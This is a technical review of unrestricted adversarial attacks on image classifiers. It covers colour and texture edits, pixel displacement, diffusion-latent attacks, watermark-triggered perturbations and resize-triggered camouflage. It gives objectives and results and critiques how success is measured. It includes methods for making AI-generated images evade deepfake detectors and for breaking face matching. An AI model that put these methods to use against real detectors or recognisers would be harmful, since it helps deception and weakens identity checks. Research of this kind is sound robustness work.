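A red car that someone repaints blue is still a car, though a photograph of it may then differ by more than 100 steps at thousands of pixel values. Unrestricted edits exploit changes of this kind. The attacker alters the picture in a way that people might accept as natural, and doesn't hold the pixel changes to a small norm. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define a successful edit $x'$ by three conditions:

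$$H(x') = H(x), \qquad f(x') \neq H(x'), \qquad |\bar{r}' - \bar{r}| \le \Delta$$

Here $H(x)$ is the label that people most often give image $x$, and $\bar{r}'$ and $\bar{r}$ are their average ratings of how modified the edited and original images look. $\Delta$ is the largest gap allowed between those ratings. People must still give the image its old label, the model must give it a different one, and the edited images must look about as unmodified as the originals. Researchers usually assume that the first and third conditions hold for attacks with a budget of 8/255, but they have to check them for unrestricted edits.

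An edit can change an image's colours, its textures or the positions of its pixels. An edit made with a generative model may change all three at once.

### Colour and texture

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, proposed a colour attack called cAdv and a texture attack called tAdv. cAdv uses a colourisation network, which turns a black-and-white photograph into a colour one. The network's inputs are the lightness of each pixel, $\ell$, a few dots of colour as hints, $h$, and a mask $m$ that marks where the hints are. The attacker leaves the network $C$ and the lightness alone and adjusts the hints and the mask to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label $t$:

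$$\min_{h,\,m}\; L\left(f(C(\ell, h, m)),\, t\right)$$

The network has learned to paint plausible colours that stop at the edges of objects, so the perturbation is large but mostly smooth. Some objects, such as umbrellas, can be any colour, but roads are nearly always grey. cAdv therefore groups the pixels into eight clusters by colour and uses the network's uncertainty to rank how ambiguous each cluster's colour is. It then takes 50 hints of the true colour from the $k$ least ambiguous clusters, and a higher $k$ keeps the result closer to the original.

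Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the network's weights instead of the hints. The colours became unrealistic and often matched the chosen label. For example, the network coloured the road blue to make a classifier mistake a car for a tench, a kind of fish.

tAdv copies texture from a second image. It passes both images through a trained VGG-19 and measures how strongly pairs of features occur together:

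$$G_{ij} = \sum_p a_i(p)\, b_j(p)$$

Here $a_i(p)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $p$ in one layer, and $b_j(p)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the same position in the next layer used. The sum runs over all positions, so $G$ describes the texture but not its location. The attack changes the first image until its $G$ resembles that of the second, with a small extra term that favours the wrong label. Textures from randomly chosen pictures left obvious marks. The best results came from using the picture in the chosen class that was most similar to the original.

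### Moving pixels

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes stAdv, an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their colours. It gives each pixel $p$ a small displacement $(\Delta u_p, \Delta v_p)$ and fills it with the value found at that offset from $p$ in the original image. If that point falls between pixels, stAdv takes a weighted average of the four nearest.

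Even a tiny movement can break a norm budget. Suppose a row of pixels has the values (0, 0, 200, 200), and each pixel takes its value from half a pixel to the right. The second pixel becomes 100, a change more than 12 times the common limit of 8 steps, though the edge has hardly moved. stAdv therefore penalises uneven movement instead of pixel changes:

$$L_{flow} = \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

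where $N(p)$ contains the neighbours of $p$. Moving the whole picture by the same amount costs nothing, while moving two neighbours in opposite directions costs a lot. In targeted white-box tests, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of handwritten digits on three networks, and on 99.6% and 98.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs on two others.

Bhattad and colleagues compared stAdv with their own attacks and two noise attacks on ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 as the source model. The table gives success rates in percent on the source model, on two other classifiers, and after JPEG compression of the image. For the last column, 598 online workers saw an original and an adversarial image for three seconds and picked the realistic one. The column gives the share of trials in which they picked the adversarial image, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

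| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | DenseNet-121 (transfer) | VGG-19 (transfer) | After JPEG | Picked as realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (noise) | 100.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 0.506 |
| C&W (noise) | 98.9 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 0.497 |
| stAdv | 100.0 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 17.6 | 0.470 |
| cAdv, $k = 4$ | 99.8 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 42.6 | 0.473 |
| tAdv | 99.0 | 24.5 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 0.433 |

stAdv transferred worse than noise, so dropping the norm limit doesn't by itself make an attack transfer. The colour and texture attacks transferred better than the two noise attacks, but those were weak baselines for transfer. C&W is designed to find small perturbations rather than transferable ones, and I-FGSM lacks the momentum that helped Dong and colleagues' images transfer. The colour and texture attacks also changed the images more than the noise did, which could explain their better transfer as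 much as the type of change does.

The versions of cAdv with different numbers of clusters ($k$) make a cleaner comparison because they share a search method. As $k$ rose from 1 to 8 and the recolouring weakened, success after JPEG compression fell from 52.3% to 38.2%, while the share of people who picked the adversarial image as realistic rose from 0.427 to 0.476. Adversarial training stopped most of the edits. On a defended ResNet-152, cAdv with $k = 4$ succeeded 12.5% of the time and tAdv 2.1%, compared with 1.4% for the noise attacks.

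Bhattad and colleagues say that their images look more natural than those of other attacks, but people in their own study found added noise hardest to spot. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Xiao and colleagues' human study found stAdv images closer to the originals than FGSM or C&W images, but C&W did slightly better than stAdv in Bhattad and colleagues' later study. Differences this small could easily depend on the images and on how strong each attack was.

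### Editing through a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, use one called Stable Diffusion, which does this work on a latent, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. Their attack, DiffAttack, has four steps:

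1. Run the denoising process backwards for 5 of its 20 steps, which turns the photograph into a slightly noisy latent $z$.
2. Denoise $z$ and decode it into a picture $x'$.
3. Compute how well $x'$ fools the source classifier, and use the gradient to change $z$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 30 times.

The full objective has two more terms:

$$\min_z\; -10\, L(f(x'), y) + 10{,}000\, \text{Var}(A(z)) + 100\, \|S(z) - S(z_0)\|_2^2$$

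$A(z)$ is a map of how strongly the diffusion model connects each part of the picture with the object's name. When the map's variance is low, the connection is spread evenly, so the model no longer locates the object. $S(z)$ describes the picture's layout, and the last term keeps this layout close to that of the unperturbed latent $z_0$.

Chen and colleagues retested three colour attacks (cAdv, ReColorAdv and NCF, which draws new colours from a library) along with DiffAttack. They also ran noise attacks with a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps. The source model was a ResNet-50, and the ten target models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and two models of a third type. They report each model's accuracy after each attack. The table converts this to an untargeted ASR over the images each model classified correctly before the attack, assuming that no attack corrected a model's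 original mistake.

| Attack | White-box ASR (%) | Average transfer ASR (%) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM (noise) | 100.0 | 43.3 | 0.356 |
| S2I-FGSM (noise) | 100.0 | 54.0 | 0.157 |
| ReColorAdv (colour) | 99.1 | 31.9 | 0.154 |
| cAdv (colour) | 97.4 | 33.6 | 0.186 |
| NCF (colour) | 87.8 | 35.1 | 0.383 |
| DiffAttack | 96.0 | 56.0 | 0.137 |

(Chen and colleagues' own average for cAdv in this test appears to include the white-box result. The table leaves it out.)

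The colour attacks fell well behind S2I-FGSM, which averages its gradients over copies of the image with altered frequencies. The apparent advantage of colour over noise in 2019 therefore disappeared against a better noise attack. DiffAttack and S2I-FGSM were almost level on average, but each was more effective on different models. S2I-FGSM cut VGG-19's accuracy to 9.2%, compared with 24.4% for DiffAttack. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, DiffAttack cut accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 63.9% for S2I-FGSM.

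A stronger search also helps noise attacks match DiffAttack. In a test with VGG-19 as the source, S2I-FGSM reduced the other models' average accuracy to 49.0%, while DiffAttack reduced it to 38.2%. Adding momentum and random resizing to S2I-FGSM lowered accuracy to 26.2% but raised LPIPS from 0.155 to 0.295. When Chen and colleagues removed DiffAttack's controls on layout, it lowered accuracy to 25.5% with an LPIPS of 0.279. The two designs are about equally effective at this level of visible change. Testing the strengthened S2I-FGSM attack with a budget small enough to bring LPIPS down to 0.15 would show whether DiffAttack is more effective when the changes are subtle.

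To measure what the diffusion model contributes, Chen and colleagues replaced it with direct changes to the pixels, limited to 16/255, keeping the number of steps the same and leaving out the attention term in both versions. With Inception v3 as the source, average accuracy on undefended targets was 74.5% under the pixel attack and 66.5% under the diffusion attack. The gap was much larger on four adversarially trained models, where accuracy was 68.0% and 46.9%, and the diffusion images also had a lower LPIPS. This is good evidence that diffusion edits get past adversarial training more easily than noise from a plain iterative attack does. About 3.5 points of the 8-point gain on undefended models came from giving the diffusion model the object's name as a text prompt, which noise attacks don't use.

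When DiffPure filtered the images before Inception v3 classified them, accuracy was 27.8% under DiffAttack, 47.0% under S2I-FGSM and 21.5% under the much more visible PI-FGSM. Chen and colleagues rank DiffAttack first here because adding the filter changed accuracy least under that attack, but PI-FGSM fooled the filtered model more often. They also report that DiffAttack rarely transfers to other models when it has to produce a particular wrong label.

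### A perfect transfer rate on deepfake detectors

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, use a similar method to make AI-generated images pass as real. They also turn the image into a latent and optimise that latent, but they work only within the last one or two denoising steps and use a text description from a vision-language model to preserve the content. The method drops DiffAttack's attention term and adds standard techniques for improving transfer, including momentum and random flips, rotations and crops. It gradually raises the limit on the change to the latent from 0.05 to 0.3.

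They made this comparison in a paper on their entry to a competition for attacks on deepfake detectors. The source was a ResNet-50 and the target a DenseNet-121:

| Method | Budget | Transfer ASR (%) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4/255 | 5.23 | 0.863 |
| Noise | 8/255 | 15.35 | 0.788 |
| Noise | 16/255 | 43.38 | 0.603 |
| Latent optimisation | No pixel limit | 100 | 0.781 |

The second and fourth rows have nearly the same SSIM, so the difference in success isn't only due to a bigger visible change. But Pei and colleagues don't say which noise attack they used or whether it also had momentum and random transformations. They add that noise failed to transfer on some images even without a limit on its size. This suggests the search was weak, because unlimited noise can turn any picture into any other, including a genuine photograph that the detector accepts.

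The task may also favour the method for a reason unrelated to the attack. A deepfake detector can rely on faint traces that an image generator leaves in the pixels, and passing the picture through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder may overwrite them. Pei and colleagues report no control in which they reconstruct the images without attacking the detector. If reconstruction alone fooled the DenseNet-121 on, say, 60% of images, most of the gain would not come from the optimised perturbation. The method won the competition, which scored each successful image by its SSIM, but only by 2,740 points to 2,709, so at least one rival method must have come close to the same balance of success and similarity.

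### Whether the true label survives

A visible change may alter what the picture shows. If a classifier gives a recoloured bird a different label, that label could be correct, yet the ASR would count it as a success for the attacker. This problem hardly affects the deepfake study, because an AI-generated image remains AI-generated however someone edits it, but it matters much more when the label depends on appearance.

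Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, tested how far an attack could go if it kept only an image's structure. They applied one brightness curve to every pixel:

$$x' = \text{sigmoid}\left(\sum_i w_i\, x^{\gamma_i}\right)$$

The exponents $\gamma_i$ are fixed, and the attacker trains the weights $w_i$ once and uses them on every image. Pixels that were equally bright stay equally bright. For example, a white 7 on black might become a dark 7 on light grey. The curve cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defended digit network to 9.79%, while the best norm-limited attack on a public leaderboard had cut it only to 88.79%. Peng and colleagues concede that this comparison is "a bit unfair".

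The digits in their examples are still easy to read, so a change in the correct label is probably not the main problem here. With one undefended network as the source, accuracy was 9.74% on that network, 9.74% on a second and 8.92% on a third. The standard test set has 974 eights and 892 fives among its 10,000 digits, so a network that called every image an 8 would score exactly 9.74%, and one that called every image a 5 would score 8.92%. Peng and colleagues noticed that a network tended to give the altered images the same label. The near-perfect transfer therefore seems to come from networks failing on images unlike any in their training data. This is a real failure, but the attacker has almost no control over which wrong label the network gives.

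For colour images, they found that attacks with high success rates produced pictures that were less authentic and harder to tell apart. A follow-up, *Structure Matters* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), brought back a limit on the size of the changes. Its structure-preserving attack (SPA) divides the brightness range of each colour channel into 255 intervals and shifts all values in the same interval by the same amount. If it raises a red value of 100 to 115 in one pixel, it does the same in every other pixel with that red value. SPA uses PGD to find the best shifts. On CIFAR-10, it can change values by up to 20/255, compared with 8/255 for ordinary PGD, and Peng and colleagues argue that the images look about equally natural.

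SPA beat PGD on networks adversarially trained with PGD, which Peng and colleagues credit to SPA's larger budget. Raising the budget increased both white-box and transfer success. Using more intervals gives the attacker more freedom, but it soon stopped improving white-box success and tended to reduce transfer success. Like a mask, the structure rule can't raise the best possible white-box result at a given budget. It might make a larger change acceptable, but that depends on how people see the images. Peng and colleagues supported this idea with sample pictures and didn't ask people to label them.

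Their transfer score is also a poor measure of attack success. They define transferability as the inverse of the average gap in accuracy between source and target models. SPA beats PGD by 28.5% on this measure, but an attack that had equally little effect on every model would score even higher.

Chen and colleagues found a case in which the label very probably did change. They attacked two ResNet-50 networks, one trained to recognise bird species and the other car models, and tested how well the attacks transferred to two other networks for each task. The table gives the average accuracy under attack, in percent.

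| Attack | Bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 75.4 |
| NCF (colour) | 18.3 | 42.2 |
| cAdv (colour) | 38.2 | 62.8 |
| ReColorAdv (colour) | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| S2I-FGSM (noise) | 31.6 | 25.1 |
| DiffAttack | 18.0 | 14.1 |

NCF and cAdv were far more effective on birds than on cars, while the noise attack and DiffAttack were slightly less effective. Chen and colleagues explain that colour distinguishes many bird species, such as the clay-colored sparrow, so recolouring a bird changes its true attributes and inflates the success rate. A car's model doesn't depend on its paint colour. But bird classifiers presumably also rely more on colour than car classifiers do, so they would make more mistakes even if a birdwatcher could still name the species from its shape. ReColorAdv also changes colours but was almost equally effective on birds and cars, so not every colour change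 has this effect. Asking birdwatchers to label the edited pictures would distinguish between the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues didn't do this.

Their own attack, DiffAttack, is open to a similar doubt because they judged its images with automated scores. The doubt is greatest for targeted edits that borrow from the target class. tAdv, for example, takes its texture from an image of the target class, so a strong edit could make the target label partly correct.

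Most human studies of these edits test whether the edited picture looks real, not whether people still see the same thing in it. Bhattad and colleagues asked workers to choose which picture looked real. A sparrow convincingly recoloured as another species would pass that test, while a visibly tinted photograph of a car would fail it even though people would still recognise the car. Sharif and colleagues did ask people what the pictures showed, but they studied norm-limited perturbations rather than these edits.

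Fazlija and colleagues distinguish keeping the label from hiding the edit, and their experiment tests the second. They excluded colour-blind participants and collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people. None of the three colour attacks and three diffusion-based attacks they tested produced imperceptible images, and GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six. The ratings undermine the claim that such edits go unnoticed, but they don't show that any labels changed. An attacker could make the colour change milder and add a little noise to make up for the lost strength, but the ASR would then no longer measure the effect of colour alone.

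## Edits that leave an invisible residual

An attacker who recolours a photograph and then adds faint noise has made two changes, and people can see only one of them. It helps to write the two separately:

$$x_{adv} = E(x) + r$$

Here $E(x)$ is the image after the visible edit, and $r$ is the invisible residual, the rest of the change, which people can't see. If there is no visible edit, $E(x) = x$ and the residual is the whole perturbation, as in an ordinary attack with a small budget.

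The residual is the difference between the adversarial image and the edited image, not between the adversarial image and the original. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 100. The edit brightens them to 130, and a residual of (+4, −4) takes them to 134 and 126. The difference from the original is (34, 26), which is mostly the edit. If software then shrinks the image by averaging the pair, the result is 130, so the edit survives and the residual disappears. A residual of (+4, +4) would have survived in full, so surviving resizing or compression doesn't show whether a change belongs to the edit or to the residual.

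Someone who has only the original and adversarial images can divide the difference between them into an edit and a residual in many ways. The difference in the example could also be described as an edit of 32 and a residual of (+2, −6). Researchers who want to study the residual need to save the edited image $E(x)$ before adding the residual $r$, and to check that people can't tell $E(x)$ from $E(x) + r$.

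Papers also use the word "residual" for other things. In the Residual Perturbation Attack, a method for improving transfer, it refers to gradients.

### A test with four versions of each image

To find out what the residual contributes, a researcher can measure the ASR on the clean image, the edit alone, the residual alone ($x + r$) and both together. For clean images, the "ASR" is simply the model's ordinary error rate. The interaction is

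$$I = A_{both} - A_{edit} - A_{residual} + A_{clean}$$

Suppose the attack success rate is 5% for clean images, 20% with the edit alone, 15% with the residual alone and 60% with both. The edit alone adds 15 points and the residual alone adds 10, so the combined rate would be 30% if the effects were additive. The interaction is the remaining 30 points. The residual adds 10 points to the success rate on clean images and 40 points on edited ones.

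The test only works if the same $r$ is added to both the clean image and the edited image. If the attacker computes a separate residual for each, the one for the edited image may be more effective because the search went better. A random pattern of the same size is a useful extra control. If it works as well as $r$ on the edited images, the edit has probably made the model's prediction so unstable that any small disturbance changes it.

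Success rates near 0% or 100% distort the interaction. If the edit and the residual each fool the model 95% of the time, the combination can raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points, so the interaction comes out strongly negative.

A large positive interaction in success rate can also occur when the effects of the edit and the residual on the classifier's scores simply add up. Suppose the correct label leads by 10 points, and the edit and the residual each cut the lead by 6. Neither alone changes the predicted label, but together they do. If every image behaved this way, the interaction would be 100 percentage points. A researcher can check for this by recording the lead as well as the predicted label.

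### A colour change with noise on top

In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, combined a colour edit with ordinary noise. Their colour attack, ReColorAdv, applies a single function to every pixel:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \rightarrow (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

The attack applies the same function to the colour $x_i$ of every pixel, so two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. The attacker chooses new colours for a grid of points in colour space, and the software interpolates between the eight nearest grid points for every other colour. A limit on how far each colour can move keeps the edit moderate, and a penalty discourages similar colours from moving in different directions. The attacker uses PGD to find the function.

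Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining noise with a colour function can produce some images that neither can produce alone. For example, suppose two grey pixels both have the value 0.8, the function can scale all brightness values up or down by 10%, and noise can change each value by up to 0.03. The function can darken both pixels to 0.72, and noise can then change one to 0.75 and the other to 0.69. Noise alone can't reach these values because both are more than 0.03 from 0.8, and the function alone can't because it must give both pixels the same value.

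The experiments used CIFAR-10 images and a noise budget of 8/255. The table shows error rates in percent, converted from the reported accuracies, and adds the interaction in percentage points. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

| Network | Clean | Colour only | Noise only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.8 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −89.2 |
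| Adversarially trained on noise | 15.2 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 91.1 | −12.5 |
| Trained with TRADES | 15.6 | 40.8 | 46.4 | 78.0 | +6.4 |

The undefended network can't be used to measure how colour and noise combine, because each alone fools it almost every time. The network trained on noise has the same problem, but less severely. Colour alone adds 34.2 points to its error rate and noise alone adds 54.2, which would bring the total to 103.6% if the effects added up. The sum stays below 100% only for the TRADES network, where combining colour and noise raises the error rate by slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

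Another benchmark, which avoids impossible totals, multiplies the shares of accuracy that remain after each attack. Colour alone leaves the TRADES network with 70% of its original accuracy, and noise alone leaves it with 64%. If the attacks acted independently, both together would leave about 45% of the original 84.4%, or 37.6%, but the measured accuracy was 22.0%. For the network trained on noise, the same calculation predicts 18.3%, but the measured accuracy was 8.9%. Images that resist one attack probably tend to resist the other too, which would raise accuracy above these predictions. The shortfall is therefore fairly good evidence that the two changes reinforce each other.

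This comparison is weaker evidence about the residual. Laidlaw and Feizi compared whole attacks and gave no indication that the noise in the combined attack was the same noise they tested alone. An attacker who searches for the noise after or along with the colour change can fit it to the recoloured image. To measure the residual's own effect, Laidlaw and Feizi would have had to add the noise from the combined attack to the original photographs.

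Adding noise to the colour change increased visibility, as measured by LPIPS, only slightly and sometimes reduced it. At a given attack strength, the combination had the lowest LPIPS score. The noise therefore plausibly counts as an invisible residual, although the comparison didn't test whether people could see it.

### A perturbation that a watermark activates

The clearest interaction comes from face recognition. Yao, Jain and Liu (2024), in *Adversarial Watermarking for Face Recognition*, studied images with invisible watermarks, which owners add to prove where a picture came from. One neural network embeds a 48-bit message in a photograph, leaving it nearly identical to the original, and a second network can read the message. The face recogniser converts each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as a match when the cosine similarity between their lists is at least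 0.3.

The attacker perturbs a photograph before it gets its watermark. The aim is for the recogniser to match the perturbed face correctly at first and to fail once the watermark is in place:

$$\min_{m,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -s(x + \delta,\; x_{ref}) + s(W(x + \delta,\, m),\; x_{ref})$$

Here $W$ is the watermarking network, $m$ is the message, $x_{ref}$ is another photograph of the same person and $s$ is the similarity. The first term rewards a good match without the watermark, and the second rewards a bad match with it. Yao and colleagues alternated between improving the perturbation and improving the message for 10 rounds of PGD. They let each message bit take values between 0 and 1 during the search, then rounded it.

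The test used two photographs of each of 1,000 people. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the recogniser failed to match, and the interaction in percentage points.

| Version of the photograph | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Watermark only | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Perturbation only | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 97.6 |
| Interaction | +59.3 | +88.0 |

At 2/255, the perturbation alone cuts matching failures by 10.4 points, but on watermarked photographs it raises them by 48.9. The paper's headline accuracy drops, 67.2 points at 2/255 and 95.9 at 4/255, compare perturbed photographs with and without the watermark, so they include the accuracy the perturbation added before watermarking. Compared with clean photographs, accuracy on perturbed, watermarked photographs fell by 56.8 points at 2/255 and 79.4 at 4/255.

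The interaction is large because the attacker optimised for it. The first term of the objective makes the perturbation harmless alone, and the second makes it harmful with the watermark. The experiment shows that such perturbations exist within a small budget, not that watermarks generally make photographs easier to attack. An ordinary white-box attack at 4/255 could probably have caused about as many failures without a watermark. Relying on the watermark makes the attack harder to detect, because the perturbed image would pass a check made before watermarking.

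The four versions also differ in more than which parts they contain. The watermarking network takes the perturbed photograph as input, so it may add a different pattern than it would to the clean one. The attacker also chose the message, and the best message for a perturbed photograph may differ from the one used in the watermark-only test. Repeating the test with random messages would show how much the results depend on this choice, which matters in practice because the owner of a watermarking system normally chooses the message.

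### Hiding the residual and what it costs

Attackers can make a perturbation harder to see by shrinking it, or by fitting it to the picture while keeping its size the same. Fitting it to the picture further restricts which perturbations are allowed, so it can't improve the best possible white-box attack.

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, made the perturbation smooth wherever the photograph is smooth. Their method turns an unrestricted perturbation $z$ into a smoothed one, $r$, by solving

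$$\min_r\; \frac{\alpha}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, \|\hat{r}_i - \hat{r}_j\|^2 + (1 - \alpha)\, \|r - z\|^2$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is large when pixels $i$ and $j$ are neighbours with similar colours, and $\hat{r}$ is $r$ rescaled to account for differences in the pixels' total weights. The first term penalises different changes to similar neighbours, the second keeps $r$ close to $z$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Neighbouring pixels in a clear sky must therefore change by nearly the same amount, but the perturbation can change abruptly where the sky meets a roof, because the weights there are close to zero.

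Zhang and colleagues added smoothing to two attacks. In C&W, they searched for the $z$ whose smoothed version worked best. In a version of PGD that limits $\ell_2$ length, they used a cruder method, smoothing only the gradient before each step. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the average $\ell_2$ length of the successful perturbations in brackets. In the last column, the attacker made the images on plain Inception v3, and the target was the same network behind a filter that averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

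| Attack | Inception v3, white-box | Adversarially trained Inception v3, white-box | Filtered Inception v3, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99 (4.91) | 95 (6.43) | 82 (4.75) |
| Smooth C&W | 99 (3.00) | 75 (6.22) | 68 (2.91) |
| PGD | 100 (1.80) | 100 (3.89) | 100 (5.14) |
| Smooth PGD | 96 (2.10) | 69 (7.86) | 95 (5.13) |

In the first column, smoothing leaves C&W's success rate at 99% and makes its perturbations much shorter. Zhang and colleagues call this apparent improvement surprising because they expected the extra restriction to make the attack less effective. Plain C&W could have used every one of the smooth perturbations, so its search must have missed them. Plain PGD found perturbations of length 1.80, much shorter than those from either version of C&W.

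Smoothing did lower success rates in the other results. On the adversarially trained network, C&W's success fell by 20 points and PGD's by 31, though some of PGD's drop may come from its cruder smoothing method. The fairest comparison is PGD on the filtered network, where the smoothed and unsmoothed perturbations had almost exactly the same length. Smoothing lowered its success there from 100% to 95%. C&W's success fell by 14 points in the same test, but its smooth perturbations were also 39% shorter, which could explain the drop.

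To judge how visible the perturbations were, Zhang and colleagues magnified local variation in the adversarial images. This exposed noisy patterns from several popular attacks, while the smooth C&W image looked like the magnified original. They showed only examples and didn't test whether people could tell the images apart.

### Adding one class and removing another

AdvINN is an attack that adds features of a chosen wrong class while removing features of the correct one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, a different group from the one behind DiffAttack, built it from an invertible network. Such a network loses no information, so someone who has all its outputs can recover its inputs exactly. AdvINN takes the original $x$ and a second image, $x_{tgt}$, and produces the adversarial image and what the paper calls a residual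 image:

$$x_{adv} = x - u + v, \qquad x_{res} = x_{tgt} + u - v$$

Here $u$ is the information the original loses and $v$ is the information it gains. If a pixel is 100 in the original and 128 in the second image, and $u$ is 5 and $v$ is 2, the outputs are 97 and 131. The invisible residual, $r$ in $E(x) + r$, is $v - u$, or −3. The residual image holds the discarded features along with the rest of the second image, and the classifier never receives it. The equations are only a rough description, because the network multiplies values as well as adding them, and invertibility doesn't guarantee that the sums balance.

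For each photograph, AdvINN adjusts the network until the classifier gives the wrong label. It also penalises differences from the original, weighting coarse differences twice as heavily as fine ones. The second image can be a photograph of the wrong class or a pattern designed to suggest that class. The best version starts from a plain grey image and learns the pattern during the attack.

The table shows white-box results on a ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each attack targeted the label that the classifier rated least likely. StepLL always uses that target, and PerC-AL is designed to keep the perceived colour change small.

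| Attack | Targeted ASR (%) | SSIM | LPIPS | Largest change (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90.2 | 0.881 | 0.216 | 0.04 |
| StepLL | 98.5 | 0.948 | 0.144 | 0.04 |
| C&W | 91.7 | 0.977 | 0.062 | 0.07 |
| PerC-AL | 100.0 | 0.995 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| AdvINN | 100.0 | 0.996 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

AdvINN beats PGD on both success and similarity, but this doesn't mean that invisible perturbations are stronger. In another test, AdvINN succeeded on every photograph with a budget of 4/255. PGD's failures must come from its search, because its nominal budget of 8/255 allowed those same perturbations. The budgets also weren't equal in practice, since the largest changes from C&W and PerC-AL went well past the 8/255 (about 0.03) that the paper gives for every method.

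Chen and colleagues credit the invertible network for the image quality. When they removed it and combined the two images directly, SSIM fell from 0.996 to 0.973. Replacing the invertible network with an ordinary convolutional one lowered SSIM to 0.901 and raised the average number of rounds from 321 to 1,800. These results show that the invertible network helps, though the alternatives may differ from it in more than invertibility.

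A 100% success rate also does not distinguish attacks that only just change the label from attacks that change it by a wide margin. Defences reveal some of these differences in strength. Chen and colleagues passed the images through JPEG compression, a filter that reduces the number of brightness levels, and two networks that clean images. PGD and StepLL survived these defences better than AdvINN's less visible settings did. Putting more weight on fooling the classifier made AdvINN's images more robust but also more visible. At similar visibility, AdvINN beat all the other methods under JPEG compression, while SSAH, which penalises coarse changes, did better against reduced brightness levels and one of the cleaning networks.

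An invisible residual can fool an undefended source model almost every time and still be fragile. The tests of AdvINN on other classifiers attacked each one directly, so they don't show whether its perturbations transfer.

### Embedding another picture as a watermark

A watermark can also be the attack itself. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks*, hid the features of one small photograph, the watermark, in another. A wavelet transform splits each colour channel of both photographs into a coarse band and three detail bands. The method multiplies the watermark's coarse band by 0.02 for red, 0.04 for green and 0.01 for blue, then adds the result to the original's coarse band and subtracts it from the original's detail bands.

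The method doesn't use gradients. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the software randomly picks about 100 watermark photographs, 1% of those available. It embeds each one up to twice and stops when the classifier's label changes. Attack success rates on eight networks ranged from 89.77% to 98.71% and averaged 95.47%. The rate on a vision transformer was 66.66%.

Trying 100 watermarks on each image makes a weak perturbation look strong. If a single random watermark changed the label 3% of the time, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed on 95% of images. The attempts are not independent, because some images are harder to attack with any watermark. But the 95.47% ASR still reflects both the design and the repeated search, so the ASR for a single randomly chosen watermark would measure the design better.

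As a control, Xiang and colleagues replaced the photographs with white images covered in random noise, which contain no objects, and reported an average ASR of 88.82%. The true figure is probably closer to 90%, because they give an overall ASR of 80.79% for one network whose ten class results average 90.16%. Most of the attack's success therefore doesn't depend on features from another photograph. The remaining gap of 5 or 6 points may come from those features, but the white images are also brighter than most photographs, so as watermarks they probably changed the pictures by a different amount.

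The gap was wider on the vision transformer, where noise watermarks succeeded 53.27% of the time. Results also varied a lot by class. Against three of the networks, noise watermarks succeeded on about half the images or fewer in one class, but on more than 85% in most other classes. Xiang and colleagues suggest several causes, including biases in the networks and unsuitable watermarks, but their experiments don't distinguish between them.

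### An attack that appears after resizing or compression

Most image classifiers need inputs of a fixed size, so software resizes photographs before classification. Many photographs also go through JPEG compression. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the camouflaged adversarial attack (CAA), which uses these routine steps as a trigger. A model that checks the full-size image should label it correctly, but the target model should mislabel the processed version.

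The residual has two parts:

$$r = r_{attack} + r_{camouflage}$$

The attack part lies mostly in low spatial frequencies and the camouflage mostly in high ones. At first, the camouflage cancels the attack part's effect on the model. Resizing and compression remove much of the fine detail, including much of the camouflage, and the attack part then affects the model. Both parts are small enough that the picture looks much the same before and after these edits.

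A linear example shows why leftover camouflage can weaken the attack. Suppose the correct label leads by 5 points, the attack part lowers the lead by 10, and the camouflage raises it by 9. The lead is then 4, and the model gives the right answer. If processing removes 90% of the camouflage, the rest adds only 0.9, so the lead falls to −4.1 and the label changes. If processing removes only 40%, the rest adds 5.4, so the lead is 0.4 and the attack fails. The attacker doesn't know exactly how the target will process the image, so they can't easily predict how much camouflage will be left.

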